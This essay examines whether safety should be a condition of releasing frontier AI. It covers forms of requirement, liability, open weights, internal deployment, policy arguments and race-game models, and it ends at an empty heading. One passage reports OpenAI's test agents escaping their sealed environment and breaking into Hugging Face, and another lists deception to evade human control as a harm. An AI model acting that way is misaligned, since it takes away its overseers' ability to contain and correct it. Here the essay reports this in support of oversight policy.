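# Safety as a Condition of Releasing Advanced AI, and the Competitive Pressures Against It

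## What it means to make safety a condition of release

A safety condition is a requirement that an AI developer must meet before releasing a system, which means making it available to anyone outside the company. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer may not sell a new airliner until it has shown that the plane is airworthy, no matter how many customers have ordered one. Supporters of such a rule for AI want every major system to meet a safety requirement that its developer cannot waive before the system reaches the public. It is unclear whether the rule could become established, because AI companies compete for customers and investment, and the governments that would have to enforce it compete for economic and military advantage.

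### Frontier models

The rule would apply to frontier models. An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by running a training program on huge quantities of text, images and other data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work with the same weights, from writing software to answering medical questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available. That definition comes from the commitments adopted at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists other definitions, including one that counts only models with capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety and another that takes account of the computing power used in training. It concludes that the term still has no agreed definition.

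The choice matters because it determines who has to comply. Computing power is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a California statute sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the computing power used in initial training as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, because later training and the computing power a model uses while answering now matter more than they did. Its own definition covers systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of ability tests. This follows ability more closely, but a safety rule based on it would stop covering a model that needed checking at launch once the model fell more than a year behind the best, even if its abilities had not changed. *Frontier AI Safety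 and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold and lets the boundary move with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a model has.

### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a system. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, alternating between further training and tests until it meets its specification. They then combine it with other components, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests.

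The developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, which is called internal deployment. The developer often then gives access to selected customers or testers before releasing the model generally, through an app or an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Developers can move through these levels gradually, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that they start with a small group of users and host the model themselves, so that they can still update or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

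A condition could sit at any of these steps. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on aircraft certification, sets conditions at two of them. A regulator would have to authorise a large training run before it began. During training, the regulator would list its requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would permit deployment, on stated terms, only if the finished model passed. The argument for a condition before training is that a thief who copies the weights has the whole model, even if its developer never meant to sell it. But nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so the regulator has to rely on forecasts of what it will be able to do. Just before release, the regulator has much better evidence, but a condition applied only then does not cover the earlier steps.

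### Six forms of requirement

The strength of a requirement depends mostly on who has the burden of proof and what happens if everyone else says nothing.

| Form of requirement | Who must prove what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | Critics must show that the developer broke its own policy | The developer releases the model |
| Notifying an authority | The developer supplies facts; the authority must find grounds, and a power, to intervene | The developer releases the model once it has filed the notice |
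| Self-certification | The developer must hold evidence that the model meets a standard; the authority must later show that the evidence is wrong | The developer releases the model on its own declaration |
| Testing by an outsider | An independent evaluator produces evidence; nobody has to act on it | The developer releases the model after the test, whatever the result |
| Power to block | The authority must show that the model is too dangerous | The developer releases the model |
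| Approval before release | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |

The first two require only information. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe registration with an authority as close to a check-the-box exercise that lets a government keep watch and respond to accidents, whereas a licence requires officials to review and deliberate before they grant it. Self-certification and outside testing add a standard to meet. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) explains that an audit, unlike a published code of conduct, is meant to show that an organisation meets a baseline set in advance.

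Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval before release as a regime in which the regulator requires testing and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that the testing requirement and the veto strengthen each other. Because the firm needs the regulator's consent, the regulator can dictate how the firm runs its tests, and because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, the firm tests more than it otherwise would. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that a range of proposals share the same reasoning for putting the burden on developers, which is that developers know more about their models than regulators do and so should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance.

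A law can require firms to prove safety and still allow release by default. According to *Certified Safe*, the American drug law of 1938 required firms to submit evidence of safety but gave the regulator only 60 days to refuse. Under a deadline like that, an overworked regulator will let through products it hasn't had time to review.

In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder has finished a model and plans to launch it before its rival, Birch, launches in three weeks. Alder's staff run a biological-weapons test in which volunteers with no training in biology try to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine. The model provides more help than the limit Alder set in advance.

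If the only requirement is a published policy, Alder can follow the policy and hold the model back, or it can revise the policy, post the new version and launch on schedule. Under a duty to notify, Alder must send the result to the authority but may launch the same day. Self-certification is harder to satisfy, because Alder cannot honestly sign the declaration. It will probably add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, repeat the test and sign. Alder itself judges whether the second test was hard enough, and the authority may not look into it for months. With mandatory outside testing, Alder must give the model to an independent evaluator, who may well find the same problem. Customers and journalists may hear of it, and the launch may slip while the evaluator works, but Alder is still free to launch.

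An authority with the power to block a release can stop Alder only if it learns of the result in time and can defend its order. Only a requirement for approval before release lets the failed test prevent the release without action by anyone else. Alder then has to fix the model, show that the fix works and apply again, even if Birch launches in the meantime.

Real tests seldom produce such a clear failure. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Whether a model with that result can be released depends on who bears the burden of proof. It can be released if an authority must show that it is dangerous in order to block it, but not if the developer must show that it is safe in order to get approval.

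### When a requirement is binding

Alder's managers would obviously object to any of the stricter forms by asking, "What about Birch?" A safety condition is binding only if it passes three tests: coverage, enforcement and no waiver.

Coverage means that the condition applies to every relevant developer. If Birch is exempt because it trains its models abroad, or because its model falls just under a computing threshold, Alder loses the market to Birch by holding back its own model, and the dangerous capability may reach the public anyway.

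Enforcement means that someone other than the developer decides whether it has complied and can make it abide by that decision. A penalty smaller than what a three-week lead over competitors is worth would hardly count. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology firms often treat fines as a routine annual expense, while a drug company that fails to satisfy its regulator cannot sell its product.

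No waiver means that the condition still holds when a rival is ahead. An authority may change its standard because a test turned out to be faulty or a new safeguard works, but not because Birch or a foreign state is about to launch. Releases are commonly judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and this can have the same effect as a waiver. Once Birch has launched a model that gives the same help with pathogens, Alder can argue that its own model adds almost no risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that such small increases can add up to a substantial one over successive releases.

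A safety requirement can be binding without being strong, and strong without being binding. A duty to notify can pass all three tests without keeping any model off the market. A system of approval before release can fail the no-waiver test if a minister may exempt national companies whenever a foreign competitor pulls ahead. To make safety non-negotiable, a requirement must be binding and must also stop the release of any model that fails it.

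### Liability and pauses

A safety condition applies before release, while liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies afterwards. Under liability alone, Alder could launch its model whenever it liked, and its reason for caution would be fear of lawsuits. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Shavell (1984) names four things that decide which approach works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm in full, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

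In Alder's case, some of the four favour liability and others favour regulation. Alder knows its model better than any official does, which favours liability. But an epidemic could cause damage far beyond the company's assets, and victims might never be able to trace the pathogen to a conversation with a particular model. A company that cannot pay in full, which lawyers call "judgment proof", has too little reason to be careful because it would bear only part of the loss. Shavell examines this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A government can use both liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither reduced risk appropriately on its own, regulation because the regulator lacks knowledge and liability because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

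A safety condition allows the release of any model that meets it, whereas a general pause stops a whole class of work, such as training models above a certain size, for a period or until some event, however careful the developer is. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, lies between the two. In practice, a condition that no developer knows how to meet has the effect of a pause until someone finds out how.

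### Two hard cases: open weights and internal deployment

With a hosted model, the developer can partly reverse a release. If Alder finds a flaw in its filter, it can fix it overnight for every user. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. Filters do not help much either, because users can switch them off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. With enough further training, users can also undo any safeguard inside the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites evidence that training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

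So the same test result means different things for the two kinds of release. A hosted model could pass because of its filter, while an open-weight model has to be safe even after a capable user has made it as dangerous as they can. Developers can test for this by attacking their own model before release. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained its gpt-oss open-weight models towards harmful uses and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. A failure is also harder to repair in an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can resist such tampering ten times more effectively than adding defences later. For Alder that would mean a new training run, and Birch would have launched long before it finished. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)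 concludes that everything a developer does before an open-weight release matters all the more because no later correction is possible.

Internal deployment poses the opposite problem, since a condition on release never applies to it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Systems used internally are often more powerful than public ones and have fewer safeguards. Companies run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. It compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where security rules apply long before any product exists.

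Kwon and Casper identify three obstacles to applying a safety condition to a company's internal use of its models. First, it is often unclear whether rules about "deployment" cover internal use, although *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the legal texts it examined could be read that way. Second, a model in internal use changes continually, so there is no finished version to test. Third, outsiders can't see the model, so there are no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to probe it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose partly addressing the third obstacle by having developers report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, which would amount to a duty to notify.

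The gap affects competition as well as safety. If an authority refuses to let Alder release its model, Alder can still use the model to design the next one, and Birch can do the same with its own. A condition that applies only to release would then hold back products while the companies kept racing to build more capable models internally.

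## The argument for a safety condition, and the objections to it

Supporters defend a safety condition in different ways, but most of their reasoning fits into one argument with five premises:

1. Some releases of AI models could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Checks before release can reduce the risk of that harm.
3. Developers left alone will check too little.
4. The gain in safety outweighs the cost of delay.
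5. The rule can reach the developers that matter.

The argument needs all five. For example, if money could always repair the harm, liability would be enough, and a rule that could not reach Birch would not be binding.

### What would support or defeat the premises

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give examples of the harms in question: a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon, one that enables catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deception. The premise about severe harm would be stronger if experiments showed that novices get much further with a model than without it, and weaker if a lack of materials and laboratory skill stopped them anyway. Incident counts are less useful evidence. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded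 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but the increase does not show that any of the harm was irreversible. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a more worrying case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's test agents escaped from their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were still being tested, though, so the case supports rules on testing and internal use at least as much as a condition on release.

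Checks can help only if testers find a danger in time and the developer can then act on it. A record of models that failed a test, were repaired and then caused no trouble would be good evidence that checks help. Dangers that regularly appear only after release would be evidence that they don't, and Anderljung and colleagues describe surprises of this kind. Users found after release that telling a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, a user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that a company had to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat a lighter assessment after release, perhaps every three months.

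The premise about developers rests on their incentives. A company earns the revenue from an early launch but bears only part of the harm if the launch goes wrong, and in models of racing, a close rival can make it more careless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the market punishes companies more when harm is easy to trace to their products. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the failure to a product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which harms social media causes, so the platforms suffer much less. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If they are right, developers will neglect the harms that are hardest to trace. The best evidence would be a record of how long developers test when a rival is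 close and what they do with bad results, but outsiders seldom see one. August, who audits AI systems, says that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside learned of the break-in, and that most organisations she visits keep no record of near misses.

Whether the gain outweighs the delay depends on two uncertain quantities. Suppose that a condition delays benefits worth $10 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The condition is worth having if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than one in a thousand, so someone who estimates the reduction at one in a hundred should accept it, while someone who estimates it at one in a hundred thousand should reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI risk differ by orders of magnitude because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events, as car insurers do, nor a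 precise model, as poker players do. They think the cost of restricting AI is just as hard to estimate. Better evidence could narrow the range, and records from other industries, such as the measured costs of drug approval, give some idea of what delay can cost.

The reach of a safety condition depends on how expensive a dangerous model is to build and how quickly others can copy it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals partly assume frontier models will keep needing large resources. The speed of copying varies in their examples. Google DeepMind had a model that beat GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, while outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them publicly within a week. A licensing system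 would fail if millions of people could afford to build a frontier model. It could still work if developers moved abroad, because a government can regulate the models that people in its territory use, and few companies want to abandon a large market.

### From algorithms to frontier models

The idea of putting software through something like drug approval is older than today's chatbots. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, published a short version in 2016 and a full law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms*, in 2017. The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Tutt was concerned about machine learning because it produced errors that even the programs' makers often could not predict or explain. For example, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson had answered "Toronto" to a question about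 US cities, and its engineers could only guess why.

Tutt thought courts and markets would respond too slowly to such errors. Buyers cannot easily judge a complex algorithm, victims may be unable to work out who is responsible, and some of the harm could be grave. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity, leave the great majority alone and require approval before sale for certain dangerous uses. The maker of a self-driving car, for instance, might have to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The agency could also restrict how a product is used, for example by approving a cruise-control program for highways only.

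Tutt's agency would judge an algorithm against its intended use, but a frontier model has no single intended use. Six years later, Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating the model itself, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and copies spread fast. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. Under their proposed standards, a developer could release a model freely if it posed no severe risk, would have to add strong safeguards if it had both dangerous and safe uses, and would have to withhold it if nobody could control its severe risks. They considered licences justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they thought licensing might be an excessive burden for the systems of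 2023.

By 2026 several prominent people thought there was enough evidence to justify stronger measures. Anthropic had supported laws requiring transparency in 2025, but in June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft. He cited the hacking ability of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed that outside experts test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. By September he was also calling for a slower pace of development, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed.

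Other proposals are stricter. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, wants an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. That would require approval before release, whereas Amodei's plan seems closer to a power to block release. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute proposed in December, would require independent tests before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Because it applies to use as well as deployment, it might cover internal deployment. August asks for less. She believes that no company or country can risk stopping first, so she would settle for registration before deployment, a legal deadline for reporting incidents, and audits that extend to testing environments.

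### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has argued for many years that inventors should not need prior approval, a principle he calls permissionless innovation. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) compares the precautionary principle to a traffic light that starts at red, where developers wait for permission, and permissionless innovation to one that starts at green. He objects to basing policy on fear of hypothetical worst cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his work to support a similar complaint, that the urge to legislate usually exceeds the justification for it. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that, in Thierer's view, the government should enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through informal standards. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier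 AI Regulation*, also prefers existing law, applied sector by sector. He responds to a proposal to make companies test internal models before using them to build new ones by asking who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes an exception to Thierer's principle for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, and Thierer, Castillo and Russell likewise leave room for a "compelling case" in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. Supporters of a safety condition can therefore accept the principle and argue that advanced AI falls under the exception. Amodei does more or less this when he writes that the risks are now clearly here. The dispute is then about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts anyone.

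Tutt replied differently, arguing that regulation would come anyway and that a country that waited would write its rules after a disaster, as the United States did with medicines. A follower of Thierer could answer that people who write rules in advance also make serious mistakes. Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, and they mention forecasts of solar power's growth that were too low for more than a decade.

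### Resilience instead of control at the source

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that checks on a model can do much to prevent misuse. They regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually through the economy and that people can govern with familiar methods. They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Refusing such requests would deprive honest users of a useful tool, but fulfilling them would help fraudsters take people's money. They see email filters, safer browsers and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials as better defences. They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think a country relying on licences would be badly exposed if someone stole a model's weights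 or found a much cheaper way to train one.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cite automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. These tools, which anyone could download, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them to test and repair their own systems, and no government had to restrict the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that adjusting to internet attacks in general was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

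But resilience takes time and money, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that the US government has done little to build it. A safety condition could give defenders time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help in the short run, but they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A few months may be long enough for a software company to fix the flaws a new model can find, but far too short for every hospital and school to install the fixes. Defense could be even harder in biology, where Amodei believes attackers have a strong advantage. Anderljung and colleagues want both kinds of protection, including screening by companies that make synthetic DNA.

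Some critics reject the premise that AI is normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs, but argues that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. If so, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such worries by calling for policies that help whether or not AI is normal. Many of their suggestions do, such as reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers. An exception is encouraging open-weight models, which they concede could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

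### Protection for incumbents

Large companies can absorb the cost of approval more easily than small ones. Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at roughly a billion dollars per drug, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He meant to show how much society already asks of drug makers, but a cost that high would deter a start-up. When Amodei published his plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

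Open-weight developers also cannot comply with a rule that requires them to monitor every user or withdraw a faulty model, and some earn little or nothing from their models. If these developers stopped publishing models, more applications would depend on the same few, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker who found a flaw in one could then exploit it in every application that used that model. Researchers outside the leading companies would also lose the access they need to study safety.

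The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a high enough threshold would exempt start-ups and universities, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller firms that the rule does cover. But as training gets cheaper, an exempt developer may build a model as dangerous as those the rule was written for, and the government will have to choose between protecting small firms and covering every dangerous model.

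Incumbents can also benefit from a rule by shaping it. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency that depends on Anthropic or OpenAI for its expertise would be vulnerable to capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using independent experts and making officials wait before they can take jobs in the industry. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the test.

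### Government power over which models exist

An authority that approves models decides which ones the public may have. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this power to grow, because officials trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable hosted models, and perhaps the publication of research. As an early sign, they cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. They also recall that the government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. In their 2025 essay, they also argue from principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

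Supporters reply that a law can limit the power it creates. Amodei would confine that power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Narrow limits also draw criticism. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft that would let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, and that opponents accused Anthropic of letting companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

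A ban on waivers would remove one opportunity for abuse, because officials could not excuse any company, whether a national champion or a friend's business. Officials could still fail a company for political reasons, so developers would need published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of this disagreement is about timing. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. People can easily control a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to control.

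Supporters of early rules emphasise how quickly control can disappear. Tutt warned that algorithms could go from "too soon" to regulate to "too late" almost instantly. Open weights are an extreme case, because developers lose control of them on publication. Opponents emphasise how little anyone knows at the start. Amodei now favours binding rules, but his experience with Anthropic's own safety policy supports the opponents' point. He writes that when a list of requirements for future models is fixed in advance, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Legislatures usually cannot correct such mistakes as quickly as a company can.

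The dilemma also applies to regulation. Lawmakers can design a new licensing agency as they like, but they do not yet know how it will use its powers. Once companies, officials and court decisions depend on the agency, lawmakers will find it hard to change. Anyone who cites Collingridge as a reason to act early should therefore also say how to undo a bad rule.

One compromise is to require a test by law but let experts revise its contents. This makes mistakes easier to correct and gives officials more discretion. Another is to require approval only for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model, and to rely on monitoring and withdrawal for hosted models. That would place the heaviest burden on open-weight developers.

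### Facts and values

Four of the premises are mainly claims of fact. Experiments and records can in principle show whether a model could help a novice start an epidemic, whether tests detect such dangers, how developers behave without regulation, and whether a law can constrain those developers. But someone still has to decide what counts as "severe" harm and "too little" checking.

Whether the gain justifies the delay is partly a question of values, so two people could agree on every test result for Alder's model and still disagree about whether Alder should be allowed to release it. The answer depends on facts such as the size of the risk and the length of the delay. But no measurement can settle how to weigh a small chance of mass death against medicines that arrive a year late, how much the lives of future generations should count, whether a state may restrict developers who have harmed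 nobody, or who should bear the burden of proof while the facts remain uncertain.

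## Game models and role-play exercises of a race

The argument assumes that developers left alone will check too little and that a rule can reach the developers that matter. Both premises depend on how competitors react to one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of such reactions, helps to work out when a developer would gain by cutting safety and how a rule would change that, though it can't show how dangerous AI is.

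### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, are competing for a prize worth 10, which could stand for $10 billion. Each lab must either test its model fully before release or rush. A tested model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and an untested one has a 20 per cent chance. A disaster costs each lab D, whichever of them caused it. If both labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins. Only the winner's model reaches the market.

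Alder's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 10, minus the probability of a disaster times D:

| Alder | Birch | Alder's payoff | If D = 10 | If D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 5 − 0.02D | 4.8 | 4 |
| Rushes | Tests | 10 − 0.2D | 8 | 0 |
| Tests | Rushes | −0.2D | −2 | −10 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 5 − 0.2D | 3 | −5 |

If Birch rushes, Alder should rush too, however large D is. An untested model will reach the market either way, so the expected loss from a disaster stays at 0.2D, and rushing gives Alder an even chance of the prize instead of none. If Birch tests, Alder still gains 5 by rushing, but doing so raises the probability of a disaster by 18 percentage points. Rushing is then the better choice only if 5 is more than 0.18D, or D is below about 27.8.

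When D is 10, therefore, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and each expects 3, although each would have expected 4.8 if both had tested. When D is 50, it is an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to test if the other tests and to rush if the other rushes. Both testing and both rushing are then equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone. Alder should test if it thinks the probability that Birch will test is more than 27.8 divided by D, which is about 56 per cent when D is 50.

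The remedy depends on which game the labs are playing. In the assurance game, good evidence that Birch is testing would be enough to make Alder test. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder would rush even if it were certain that Birch was testing.

D measures only the lab's own loss. A company can lose no more than it has, so D could be below 27.8 even for a disaster that killed millions of people. It could also be far higher if the managers expected to be among the victims. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that countries racing towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people, are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The first two points amount to a higher D and a smaller prize. The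 simple game leaves out the third because the labs choose at the same time and cannot respond to each other.

Now suppose an authority fines any lab that skips the test, whether or not it wins. A fine above 5 is more than Alder could gain by rushing against either a rushing or a careful Birch, so testing becomes the best choice in both games. But the fine has to be larger if enforcement is weak. If the authority catches only half of the offenders, the fine must exceed 10, the whole prize. The same is true if only the winner pays, because two rushing labs would each expect to pay only half the time. Requiring approval before release avoids this calculation, since an untested model could not win the prize.

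### A rival outside the rule

A third lab, Cedar, is based abroad, and the rule does not apply to it. Because Alder and Birch now have to test, Cedar has probability q of winning a race it would otherwise have lost.

If Cedar's model is as risky as an untested domestic one, the total probability of a disaster is 0.02(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.02 + 0.18q. Without the rule, Alder and Birch would both rush, and the probability would be 0.2. The rule therefore reduces the risk unless Cedar is certain to win. Even if the delay gives Cedar an even chance of winning, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

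The result changes if Cedar is much more careless than the domestic labs would have been. If its model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 0.02 + 0.48q, and the rule increases the risk once q exceeds 0.375. An opponent of the rule therefore has to show that the foreign rival is more dangerous than unregulated domestic labs and that the delay gives it a substantial chance of winning.

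This calculation counts only disasters, but a government may fear Cedar's victory for other reasons. If it considers losing to Cedar as bad as a disaster, the rule does more harm than good once q exceeds about 18 per cent. The calculation also assumes that Alder and Birch would have rushed without the rule. If they would have tested anyway, the rule adds no delay and gives Cedar no advantage.

### Rivals' strength, hostility and knowledge

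In the worked game the labs are equally capable and can only test or rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for differences in ability and degrees of caution. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

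Risk falls as the maximum capability rises, because a team then gains relatively little by cutting safety. Risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. Suppose the maximum capability is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. According to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, two teams would take full precautions, while five teams would run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five teams would reduce the risk to 20 per cent.

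The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the example with two teams, the risk is zero when neither knows anyone's capability. It rises to about 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to about 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows nothing must weigh the small gain in its chance of winning from cutting safety against the extra danger if it does win. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows the size of its lead. It can take full precautions if the lead is wide, but it takes almost none if the lead is tiny, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by cutting safety.

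Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more favourable conclusion about openness. In their model, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close.

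These findings complicate the case for publishing test results. Competitors can learn from them whether a developer was careful, which helps in an assurance game, but also how capable its model is, which can be harmful in a close race. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem by keeping the scores private and confirming only that the lab had done its tests.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state has little reason to take risks with safety if it is far behind, because it would probably lose anyway, or if it only mildly dislikes its opponent. The dangerous case is a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader, since it can win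 only by taking such risks. In that case, the risk can fall if the laggard catches up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes risk compensation, in which people use a technology more recklessly because it has become safer. The worked game can produce the same effect. Suppose D is 50, so that Alder and Birch can both be content to test, and researchers then halve the risk of an untested model from 20 to 10 per cent. Alder would now expect 5 from rushing alone and only 4 if both tested, so it rushes, and so does Birch. The advance in safety therefore raises the probability of a disaster from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. A binding requirement to test would prevent this.

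### When a rule helps and when it only slows progress

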